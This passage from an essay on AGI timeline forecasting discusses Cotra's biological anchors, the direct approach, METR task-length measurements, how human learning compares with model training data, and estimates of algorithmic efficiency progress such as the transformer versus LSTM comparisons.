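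For mixture-of-experts models, the data estimate also depends on whether one counts active or total parameters. For Kimi K3, this choice changes the estimate by a factor of 27. Hilton and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, measuring such models by their operations per forward pass, which would favor the active count.

### From error to ability

Even a perfect scaling law would predict only the loss. We could know that a model's loss will fall from 1.9 to 1.8 without knowing whether it will be able to manage a software project. Kaplan and colleagues compare this with economic growth, which can be smooth overall without indicating which technologies are behind it.

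The main attempt to bridge this gap without biology is the "direct approach", which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed at Epoch AI in 2023. It starts from the difference between a model's loss and the floor, which measures how much evidence each token gives, on average, to an ideal judge trying to tell human text from the model's. If the difference is 0.01 and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs about 460 tokens, since ln 100 is about 4.6. If the difference were ten times smaller, the judge would need about 4,600.

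The next step is to choose a length of text that would represent transformative work, such as the length of a scientific paper. If a judge can't tell the model's papers from those of human scientists, the model can presumably do what the scientists do when they write them. The scaling law then gives the compute needed to make the model's papers that hard to distinguish. Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound, because a model might do the work well without imitating people so closely. Real judges also notice less than an ideal one, so fooling them should take less compute.

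The argument assumes that the scaling law holds far beyond the models used to fit it, that there is enough text of the right kind, and that imitating a finished paper requires the abilities that produced it, including those used in any experiments. The floor is also uncertain, because nobody can observe it directly and it is estimated in the same fit as the other constants.

The estimate depends heavily on the chosen length. In Chinchilla's formula, the gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks roughly with the sixth root of compute, so making a model indistinguishable over texts ten times as long takes about a million times as much compute. A forecaster who is unsure whether to require an essay or a book is therefore unsure about the compute by many orders of magnitude.

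The direct approach avoids guessing how brains compute, but it relies on a known method, which is reasonable for an upper bound. Epoch AI combines the bound with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to forecast a date, and describes the result as an illustration of what well-informed extrapolation predicts.

### Long tasks from short lessons

Developers now train language models on next-token prediction and then with reinforcement learning. Cotra's largest uncertainty is directly related to whether this training is enough for long tasks.

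The best-known measurements come from METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. In January 2026 it estimated this length at about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to METR, the figure for leading models had grown about sixfold in nine months. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

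These numbers are rough. An analysis by METR (March 2026) found that most reasonable changes to its statistical model would lower the recent estimates, though generally not below the wide intervals it had already given. The estimates also don't measure how long an AI model can work unsupervised, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

In his 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses METR's results to judge Cotra's three classes. He rules out the class of seconds because models can already do most tasks of that length but are not AGI. He thinks the class of years is unlikely because most human projects take less than a year or can be divided into parts that do. That leaves hours to days as the most plausible class. He adds that keeping only this class would hardly change Cotra's forecast, because it lies near the middle of her range.

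But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each lesson during training. A model can learn from very short lessons and still do long tasks. The models that have passed METR's tests of several hours learned mostly by predicting single tokens, which is evidence for short horizons in Cotra's sense.

A calculation with invented but reasonable numbers shows how the average horizon can be short even when some tasks are long. Suppose a model learns to predict 10^13 tokens of text and then attempts 10 million programming tasks. Each attempt takes 100,000 tokens, about seven hours at reading speed, and earns a single reward at the end. The model has then processed 1.1 × 10^13 tokens and received feedback slightly more than 10^13 times, so the average horizon is 1.1 tokens, or less than a third of a second. With a hundred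 times as many tasks, the average would still be only 11 tokens, about three seconds.

Cotra had considered this possibility. One view she described was that predicting text would teach a model most of the concepts it needed, and a little extra training would then be enough for the longer skills. When she began her research, she found it more intuitive that long lessons would account for most of the computation, but by the end she was very uncertain. She had also suggested training models on short reasoning steps that they could chain together, which is close to how present models work through long problems. These methods were in use well before 2030.

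The models that do this work were also trained with far less compute than even her short-horizon median, which is about a million times the compute used to train GPT-4. They are not yet transformative in her sense, so they don't refute the estimate. But they show that a model can handle projects lasting hours without being trained mostly on examples that last hours. The case for long horizons now depends mainly on abilities that such tests don't measure, such as learning an unfamiliar job over several months.

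## What human learning and evolution show about data needs

People can learn an unfamiliar job in a few months, after a childhood in which they heard and read far fewer words than a language model does in training. Forecasters have drawn very different conclusions from this, depending on whether they compare an AI's training with one person's life or with evolution.

### Words and tokens

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes about 200 million words by age 18. The hourly rate is a guess, but others arrive at similar totals. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest in training language models on little text, treat 100 million words as typical of human language acquisition.

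Llama-3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times Patel's figure for a person. Patel thinks the newest models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions, which would be up to a million times the human figure, but developers seldom publish the number.

Cotra described a much smaller gap. She equated GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens with about 100 human lifetimes, but she treated a lifetime as 32 years of nonstop reading. By Patel's count, GPT-3 was trained on as many words as 1,500 people read while growing up.

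### The computation of a lifetime

One of Cotra's biological anchors skips parameters and examples altogether. It starts from the computation a brain performs while its owner grows up and reaches peak productivity, which she put at a billion seconds, or 32 years:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This is only ten times what DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft program. Cotra thought AI would need more than a brain does, and "somewhat arbitrarily" raised the median a thousandfold, to 10^27 FLOP. She had four reasons:

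- Existing models already needed much more experience than a person gets. AlphaStar had trained for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes, and OpenAI's Dota 2 program for 200.
- Her tenfold increase from the brain's runtime compute to a transformative model's raises training compute about a hundredfold, because a larger model also needs more examples.
- Paul Christiano had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. Inventions tended to be 10 to 1,000 times worse in the energy they use while running, but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in what they cost to make. Cotra thought training was more like making something than running it.
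- Babies may be born with a feel for faces, language and the behavior of objects. Researchers would have to build this into a model by trial and error, or the model would have to spend computation learning it.

She still gave this anchor only 5% of her total weight, mainly because she thought somebody would probably have trained a transformative model already if $30 million to $1 billion were enough. AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train, but many companies could have afforded the larger sums, and she thought a transformative model would add hundreds of trillions of dollars a year to the economy. She therefore ruled out any requirement below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of anything between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 10^28 FLOP.

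Later models support her doubts about the methods then available. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP, over ten lifetimes' worth, and it was not AGI. But another of her reasons for doubt now looks weaker. She thought the anchor could most plausibly hold if a transformative model needed only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per subjective second and could learn from examples lasting 1 to 10 seconds. She considered the first condition quite unlikely and the second somewhat unlikely. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per second at reading speed and learned mostly from single tokens. It isn't transformative, but small models trained on short examples have proved far more capable than she expected.

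People learn from far fewer words than language models do, but they may use more than 10,000 times as much computation per word. If a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, it has performed about 6 × 10^23 operations by the age of 18, or 3 × 10^15 for each word the person has encountered. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. In some problems, learning theory allows more computation to make up for less data, though much of what the brain computes has nothing to do with words.

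### The computation of evolution

Cotra's highest anchor counts the computation in the brains of all the animals that lived between the first neurons and modern humans. Neurons probably appeared about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10^16 seconds. For the number of animals alive at any time, she used nematodes, a group of tiny worms with a population somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22. A nematode has several thousand synapses, and she allowed it 10,000 FLOP/s:

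10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Large brains hardly change the total. The brains of the seven billion people alive when she wrote together performed about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms, and for most of history there were far fewer people.

She did not adjust this figure for the difference between engineers and nature, although she could think of ways to improve on evolution. Populations grow as large as their habitat allows, which is probably much larger than an efficient search would need. An animal's survival also depends heavily on luck, while engineers can test directly for the behavior they want. But her figure could also be too low, because it leaves out whatever came before neurons, and simulating the chemistry of very simple animals might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

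Her best evidence for reserving only a 10% probability for still higher requirements was how little progress evolution makes per unit of computation compared with machine learning. Training AlphaStar took less computation than the world's animals perform in one second, so at evolution's rate of progress AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like creatures.

One weakness of the argument is that we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, no matter how unlikely that was. If most planets with 10^41 FLOP's worth of animals never produce anything like a human, then repeating the search once might well fail. But engineers aren't limited to repeating it, and AlphaStar shows that they can do much better on at least some tasks.

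### What people inherit

The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so it matters a great deal which one corresponds to training an AI.

A common argument for counting evolution as part of human learning is that hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the newborn's brain, whereas a neural network starts from random numbers. On this view, the trillions of tokens used to train a model should be compared with evolution and childhood together, not with childhood alone.

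The usual reply is that the genome is too small to hold much information from evolution. It contains about 750 megabytes, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins. Kimi K3's parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much as the whole genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador discussed this limit in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Identifying one of 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing the destinations of 10^14 connections would take nearly 4 × 10^15 bits. The genome holds only 6 × 10^9 bits, so it can contain rules for growing the brain's connections but not a list of them.

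Patel concludes that evolution supplied something like the settings and goals of the training procedure, while the equivalent of training a model's parameters happens within each person's life. Zador drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same limit. He argued that compact rules can give animals highly structured brains at birth, and that this structure explains their fast learning more than any clever learning algorithm does.

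I think the size of the genome settles less than either side needs, because something small can be very expensive to find.

A 128-bit key fits in 16 bytes, but guessing it may take 10^38 attempts. Evolution could likewise have used an enormous amount of computation to find a few megabytes of rules that now let every child learn from trillions fewer words. A human lifetime is the better comparison for AGI if engineers can work out equally good rules by thinking and experimenting, but evolution is the better one if they have to search for those rules blindly.

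Patel also replies that evolution can't explain why models need so much data even after their initial training. A programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that even if the previous 16 years count as practice, the teenager has had 1,000 to 10,000 times less experience than self-driving cars have needed. This argument counts against the idea that evolution stored a large amount of knowledge, because a trained model should already have caught up with that knowledge. The argument is weaker if evolution found a better way of learning, since people would use that all their lives.

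BabyLM provides some evidence that neural networks need a lot of data before they can learn quickly. Its organizers wanted to test models by giving them instructions and examples in a prompt, instead of retraining them for each task. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that models with so little training data could not reliably learn this way. It cites a finding that the internal mechanism for learning from a prompt develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 12 to 25 times the number of words a person meets by adulthood. An ordinary network apparently has to learn this ability from data, while people either inherit it or pick it up much faster.

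### Counting what people see

Another objection to the comparison is that words are only a small part of human experience. Patel estimates that everything a person sees, hears and touches by adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. He doubts that this sensory data explains much, because blind people and deaf people miss a large share of it and are just as intelligent as everyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading also take in fewer words.

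That shows that no single sense is essential, but a blind person still has hearing, touch and the experience of acting on the world, so it doesn't show that people could do without all of them.

The number of sensory tokens is also largely a matter of choice. Patel's range is about 25 to a few thousand tokens per waking second. Moravec describes a retina with a million fibers transmitting ten images a second, which would give 10^7 signals per second from one eye. Over 18 years that is about 4 × 10^15, or 250 times as many as Llama-3's training tokens. Depending on what we count, a person learns from 1/75,000 as much data as the model or 250 times as much. Most of the retina's signals are highly repetitive, so the second figure exaggerates what people can learn from them, but we have no natural unit for correcting it.

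Experiments so far haven't shown that current methods can replace text with sensory data. BabyLM's image-and-text track received a single entry in 2025, and it scored well below the organizers' own models. One possible reason is that the images came preprocessed, which restricted what entrants could do. Yeniçağ's *En gelişmiş yapay zekâlar bile öğrenmede bir bebeğin gerisinde kalıyor* reports another test, in which researchers from Meta, Stanford and elsewhere used about 1,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by babies and small children. Models that did well on tidy collections of pictures did much worse on this footage. Children can learn from such experience, so the difficulty seems to lie in the methods.

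### A method like the brain's

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the lifetime anchor deserves much more weight if AGI comes from a method like the brain's. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), he asks what would follow from four assumptions: human intelligence depends on a particular learning algorithm, it differs fundamentally from deep neural networks, people can understand it but don't yet, and they eventually will. He doesn't fully believe these assumptions or argue for them.

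If they hold, most of Cotra's reasons for adding a factor of 1,000 disappear. A program that learns as the brain does should need about as much data as a person, regardless of how much GPT-3 needed. Byrnes also thinks that part of the factor counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer would need to match the brain. Byrnes estimated that running this on the hardware of the time would take 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Adding a factor of 1,000 because machines are less efficient than nature would bring it to 200 megawatts.

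He expects the true factor to be well below 1 once programmers have had a few years to improve their code. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but takes far longer if it has to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Similarly, a loop of 30 neurons might produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer could replace the loop with one line of code containing a sine function. Estimates of the brain's FLOP/s include the computation needed to imitate the neurons, and a program that used the brain's algorithm directly could avoid much of it.

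On these assumptions Byrnes gives at least a 25% chance that training would cost less than $10 million, and that industrial-scale systems would follow within ten years of understanding the algorithm. Deep learning took about seven years to get from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019, and a new method could reuse many of its chips, tools and trained people. A training run could also take less than 30 years. AlphaStar's took 14 days, so one ten times as large would take 140 days on the same hardware, if the new algorithm could be split among as many chips.

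Yudkowsky's answer to the market argument is that nobody can use an algorithm that hasn't been invented. This is consistent with Cotra's estimate, which was of what training would take with the methods of 2020. Her argument is good evidence that companies didn't know how to build a transformative model for $1 billion. It is little evidence about whether someone who knew more could build one for that price, which is the question Yudkowsky raised.

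Investors have since begun to fund the search for methods that need less data. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to look for methods closer to how people learn, and estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, was seeking $500 million to $1 billion to build models that need a hundredth of the data. Tworek said he left OpenAI because such research wasn't a priority there. So the large companies may not have looked very hard, and their failure to find a better method is weaker evidence that none is within reach.

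### Training on a child's share of words

BabyLM directly tests how much a model can learn from a human amount of text. Its main track allows 100 million words, which a child would encounter in eight or nine years at Patel's rate. A smaller track allows 10 million, less than a year's worth. The text the organizers provide includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and the simplified version of Wikipedia. Since 2025 they have also limited training to about ten passes through the text.

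The 2025 contest drew 32 models. Charpentier and colleagues found that the best entries changed the network's design or its training goal. Presenting easy material before hard material, as people do with children, was popular but less effective. On language tasks, the best model in the smaller track scored 58.3. No entrant in the main track beat the organizers' best baseline, which scored 63.0 after training on ten times as many words.

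Some of the models matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on grammar tests, in which a model must prefer a correct sentence to a slightly altered, incorrect one. They did worse than people on tests of language understanding, and a separate study found that models trained on 100 million words are much worse than children at recognizing when a reply is unhelpful or beside the point. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded from the first contest that models can learn robust generalizations about language from about as much text as a person's exposure to language, but not in the way people plausibly do.

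For 2026, the BabyLM organizers kept both English tracks and added one for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). The overall score combines language tasks with measures of how closely a model's behavior resembles people's. On 8 September, the highest public score in the 10-million-word track was 42.25. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives 37.38 for the organizers' GPT-2 baseline on the same scale.

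*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI research system called Qiushi Engine developed the leading model. In a story where someone moves a key from a drawer to a box, a model can often predict the next word from nearby words without keeping track of the key. Qiushi Engine therefore hid more of the nearby clues during training, so that the model had to use information from earlier in the text. It also added shortened versions of passages, which left room in the word limit for more material.

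Even so, the networks remained poor at following such changes. Ten leading entries scored between 17 and 29 on keeping track of objects, in a test that in 2025 offered five possible answers. They scored between 36 and 41 on everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would give 37.5. Their grammar scores were much higher, at 67 to 73. Current networks trained on ten million words seem to learn a good deal about the form of language but very little about the world.

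### Using more computation on the same text

A bigger network needs less data to reach the same loss, and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many synapses as the largest models have parameters. But Patel argues that size can't explain why people need so much less data than models. In Chinchilla's formula, the parameter term and the data term are about equal when a developer has balanced model size and data. An infinitely large network would remove the parameter term, so the data term could double without raising the loss. Since the data term falls with roughly the 0.28th power of the data, this would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 2^(1/0.28), or 12, while the gap between models and people is a factor of thousands at least.

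This limit holds only for the training recipe behind the formula. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for a better recipe with the text fixed at 200 million tokens, close to Patel's figure for a childhood, and no limit on computation. With the standard recipe, repeating the text or enlarging the network helped at first but then led to overfitting. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

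They then increased weight decay, which keeps parameters small and discourages memorization, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. With this change, performance kept improving as models grew. They also trained several networks separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which helps because each network picks up somewhat different patterns. Five networks of 1.4 billion parameters did as well together as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Kim and colleagues extrapolated to infinitely many, infinitely large networks and estimated that these would match the standard recipe with 5.17 times as much text. The advantage was similar at every amount of text they tried, up to 1.6 billion tokens.

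The gain was larger when an existing Llama model received extra training in mathematics. Eight copies that trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, while one model that trained once on all 73 billion tokens, with the usual settings, scored 39.2%. That is a 17.5-fold reduction in data, but only for the extra training, since the Llama model had already been trained on a vast amount of other text.

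Mandal, Berman and colleagues went further in *q0* (June 2026), with 100 million tokens and a network of 1.8 billion parameters. They repeatedly disturbed a trained network, let it settle again and saved a copy each time, instead of training every network from scratch. Each new copy also learned from the predictions of the one before. They then weighted the copies by how well the copies worked together on text that none had seen. The idea of averaging over many models comes from Solomonoff's predictor.

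After 960 passes through the text, the combined model matched what a simple baseline would achieve with 12.9 times as much data. A well-tuned set of separate networks had already reached about 10 times on the same measure, so most of the gain came from known techniques. Mandal works at Q Labs, which runs the benchmark. The combined model answered 49% of easy school science questions correctly, so it was still far from matching a child who had learned from the same number of words.

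The computation involved was considerable:

6 × 1.8 × 10^9 parameters × 9.6 × 10^10 tokens ≈ 10^21 FLOP

This is more computation than the Tamil model's entire training run, which used 500 times as much text. It comes to about 10^13 operations for each token in the collection, compared with 2 × 10^11 per token for DeepSeek-V3 and perhaps 3 × 10^15 per word for a person. Nobody has tested whether the same saving would apply to Llama-3. If it did, Llama-3's 15 trillion tokens would fall to about 1.2 trillion, still nearly 6,000 times what a person needs.

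### Must AGI learn from as little data as people do?

People become generally intelligent after encountering about 200 million words, though they also have what the genome supplies, senses and a body. In principle, then, some method exists that needs no more than this. Researchers knew this in 1988 too, but it didn't help them predict when anyone would find such a method. Experiments on small models have reduced the data needed roughly tenfold in a few years, but they don't show how much further it will fall or how soon.

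An AGI also doesn't have to learn as efficiently as a person. Patel points out that someone who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never finish. A company can train a model on them once and then use it in billions of conversations, so even very wasteful training can pay for itself. He thinks this may be enough for jobs that consist of common tasks, but less so for jobs, such as software engineering, that regularly bring up problems unlike anything in the training data.

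The supply of text may limit how far developers can get with methods that use data inefficiently. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computation developers use for initial training grows fourfold each year. Developers can respond by paying for new examples, having models generate their own, or learning more from the text they have. Which of these they rely on will largely determine how much data the first AGI uses.

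## How much new methods have changed the requirements

Better methods keep lowering the data and computation that a given level of performance requires. If they did so at a steady rate, a forecaster could predict future requirements without knowing what anyone will discover. If a task takes *R₀* FLOP of training today, and methods improve by a factor of *g* every year, then after *t* years it will take:

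R(t) = R₀ / g^t

Cotra used a version of this formula to adjust her 2020 estimate for later discoveries. The formula works only if *g* stays about the same over time and the *g* that researchers measure on existing tasks also applies to AGI.

### Measuring progress by the computation saved

Researchers usually measure *g* by choosing a level of performance and tracking how much training computation it takes to reach. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They trained later networks until each matched AlexNet, then calculated the computation used by multiplying the operations per picture by the number of pictures processed. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet, which amounts to halving the requirement every 16 months.

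EfficientNet-b0 made 1/22 as many passes through the training images as AlexNet, and each pass took half as much computation. GoogLeNet, which is older than EfficientNet-b0, made 1/11 as many passes as AlexNet but used 2.6 times as much computation in each. A new method can therefore reduce one requirement while raising another, so data and computation per example need separate rates of change.

The factor of 44 also depends on how the researchers measured it. AlexNet's training took 90 passes, but after 62 it had already reached 99.6% of its final accuracy. If its makers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have found a saving of 30 instead of 44. The rates for other tasks were very different:

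| Task | Older and newer system | Saving | Time to halve the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | AlexNet, EfficientNet | 44× | 16 months |
| Image recognition, higher accuracy | ResNet, EfficientNet | 10× | 17 months |
| Translation | Seq2Seq, transformer | 61× | 6 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8× | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five, its rerun | 5× | 25 days |

The Go and Dota 2 results each come from one research group over a year or less, so a whole field probably couldn't sustain those rates. But even among the first three rows, the fastest rate is nearly three times the slowest.

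*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates progress statistically instead of by retraining old models. It fits a formula like Chinchilla's to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with the added assumption that parameters and data each become more effective by a constant percentage every year. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023 gives a total saving of about 22,000 times. Over the same period, the compute that developers used grew about a millionfold.

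The formula assumes a steady rate, so the study can't show that progress was steady. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the scaling law's exponents changed over time, and these fitted the data nearly as well. They warn that no comparison in their data directly shows even a 10,000-fold saving. Better methods and larger models tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate.

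Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind that study, compares the main estimates for language models. Together, their error bars span 1.1 to 300 times a year. The author's best guess is 10 times a year once all stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Over ten years, the requirement would fall about 1,000-fold at 2 times a year and nearly 10^17-fold at 50. Even if progress were steady, we would need to know the rate much more precisely to say much about the requirement at a distant date.

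### Why one multiplier can't describe a method

How much a better method reduces computation often depends on the size of the problem. Finding a name in an alphabetical list by repeatedly halving it takes about 7 comparisons for 100 names and 20 for a million, while reading the list from the top could take 100 or a million. Halving therefore reduces the worst case by a factor of about 14 for the short list and 50,000 for the long one.

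Something similar happens if two kinds of network have scaling laws with different exponents. Suppose the part of the loss that more training can remove falls as C^(−0.08) for an old method and as C^(−0.10) for a new one, where C is the training compute. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(0.10/0.08), or C^1.25. The new method's advantage, which is the ratio of the two amounts, therefore grows as C^0.25. It grows tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in compute, even without further discoveries.

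Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying all the individual savings, including the one from switching from LSTMs to transformers, gives a factor of 21.7, but the changes together reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the gains from separate discoveries can therefore greatly overstate their combined gain.

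They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimate that this ratio was about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017, and extrapolate it to 352 at a typical large budget of 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. After including Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data, and a few smaller improvements, they estimate a 3,360-fold reduction in the compute needed since the LSTM. At a budget of only 10^16 FLOP, the reduction from a decade of new methods might be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over a decade.

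The measured rate of progress also depends on which old method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who add mixture-of-experts layers to transformers, then discover nothing more but keep increasing their compute. If those layers always save a factor of 2, efficiency stops improving relative to an ordinary transformer but grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM. A forecaster could therefore measure fast, steady algorithmic progress while nobody was finding better methods.

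In Yudkowsky's view, the hardware that AGI requires depends on what its builders know. A new piece of knowledge reduces that requirement by a factor that varies with how much compute the task takes. With the exponents in the example above, a method that reduces compute by a factor of 350 at 10^22 FLOP would reduce it by a factor of 35,000 at 10^30. Cotra's median estimates of training compute were mostly at or above 10^30 FLOP, and nobody has measured the savings at that scale.

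Scale dependence may be weaker than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. Their LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so their figure for 2023 extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also put much less effort into tuning large LSTMs than transformers. Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's advantage at a factor of only 6.6 for a budget of 10^22 FLOP, about a fiftieth of Gundlach and colleagues' figure for a similar budget. But the formula Ho and colleagues use allows the advantage to grow only a little with scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), another statistical study, estimates severalfold gains each year, but assumes that they don't depend on scale because there were too few data to test this.

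The benefit of most later changes to the transformer seems not to depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with one built to an early recipe, the scaling exponents were almost identical. A forecaster might be able to treat these changes as a steady factor, but they account for only a small part of the total gain in Gundlach's estimate.

### Better data

Much of the progress that people call algorithmic may come from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training models with every combination of seven recipes and seven text collections from 2019 to 2025 and scoring them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while the same switch in recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

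Switching both at once improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. That is a third of the product of the two separate savings, which is another reason not to multiply them.

Most of the better collections were selected from the same web crawl. Patel and Han point out that choosing more carefully from a fixed stock can bring only limited gains. They also expect careful selection to matter less for large models, which have the capacity for lower-quality text. The rate for 2019 to 2025 may therefore reflect a one-time improvement.

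They think work on the models mattered mainly because it made larger training runs possible. When developers simply enlarge an old design, training becomes unstable or runs out of memory. A multiplier such as 3.7 times as much compute doesn't capture this benefit, because the old method may not match a frontier model with any amount of compute.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise finds that most of the progress among the leading models comes from more compute, not better methods. It finds the largest effects of technical progress among smaller and cheaper models, which seems hard to reconcile with compute savings that grow with scale. Better data could explain the discrepancy if it helps small models most.

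### GPT-2 without transformers

Yudkowsky proposed two tests of the steady-factor view in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. If the compute needed for a fixed task halves every two or three years, as Cotra assumed, then old methods should reproduce recent achievements with modestly more compute. One test concerns GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. If the view is right, someone should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice the compute, without transformers or any other technique invented after 2017.

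The evidence is strongly against this. Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of 7.2 for the transformer alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation gives a factor between 77 and 352, since GPT-2 used more compute than their 2017 level and less than their 2023 level. Neither team trained an LSTM to match GPT-2, so we don't have a direct measurement, but even the lowest figure is above 2.

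A defender of steady progress could reply that progress is steady but faster than assumed. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed halves every 8 months. Over two years that is a factor of 8, close to the factor of about 7 they estimated for the transformer. Yudkowsky also chose an interval that begins with one of the field's most important discoveries, so we'd expect faster progress than average. This reply works if the estimate for the transformer is about right. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the transformer brought many years' worth of average progress at once, and its value kept growing afterwards.

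### Go with the methods of 2006

The other test is to play Go at a professional level using the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top professional in 2016. The factor of 8 to 16 allows for better methods halving the compute needed three or four times in that decade.

By a rough calculation, the extra compute would let a program that relied on search alone look only about one move further ahead. A Go player often has about 200 legal moves, so looking one move further takes about 200 times as much computation, or about 14 times as much if the program perfectly skips lines that can't affect the choice. Programmers in 2006 did have a better technique, the then-new Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines instead of examining every one. AlphaGo used it too, but combined it with deep neural networks that suggested moves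 and evaluated positions, and nobody knew how to train such networks well in 2006.

Hernandez and Brown consider a later starting point, DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play simple video games. They think that simply scaling it up to AlphaGo's level "could easily have needed" 1,000 times as much compute or more. This is their judgement rather than an experimental result, but it is far above 16, even though DQN was already seven years newer than the methods in Yudkowsky's test.

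The Go test, like the GPT-2 test, is clearer evidence against Cotra's rate than against steady progress in general. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a ten-year gap would allow the methods of 2006 about 33,000 (2^15) times as much compute. We don't know whether those methods could have reached a professional level with that much.

Go also shows that the usual measurements leave out progress made before any system can do a task. Hernandez and Brown could measure progress since AlexNet because AlexNet existed, but they couldn't measure how much compute earlier methods would have needed to match it. They argue that progress is often fastest before any system has a new ability, when researchers replace a hopeless search with something practical, and that the efficiency gain at this stage can be so large that the figure means little. AGI is still at this stage, while measured rates of progress come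 from tasks that some system has already learned to do.

Cotra based her estimate of how quickly new methods reduce the computation needed mainly on the AlexNet result. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones. This difference probably explains part of the error in her forecast.

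### Chess and other long records

Chess is a better case for steady progress than Go, because chess programs improved gradually for decades. In a 2013 study, Katja Grace compared the contributions of hardware and software to progress in chess, Go and several other fields. For the games, according to Hernandez and Brown, she used published results to estimate how much a program's rating rises when its hardware speed doubles, and credited software with the rest of the improvement.

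Suppose the best program's rating rose by 1,000 points while hardware speed doubled ten times, and each doubling was worth 60 points. Hardware would explain 600 points and software the other 400. Grace found that, across the fields she studied, software had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware, mostly through small improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve. She thought her figures were probably optimistic, because people tend to keep good records of problems they are making progress on.

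The calculation assumes that doubling hardware speed improves every program by the same amount. If better programs gain more from faster hardware, some of the improvement comes from the combination, and there is no correct way to divide that part between hardware and software.

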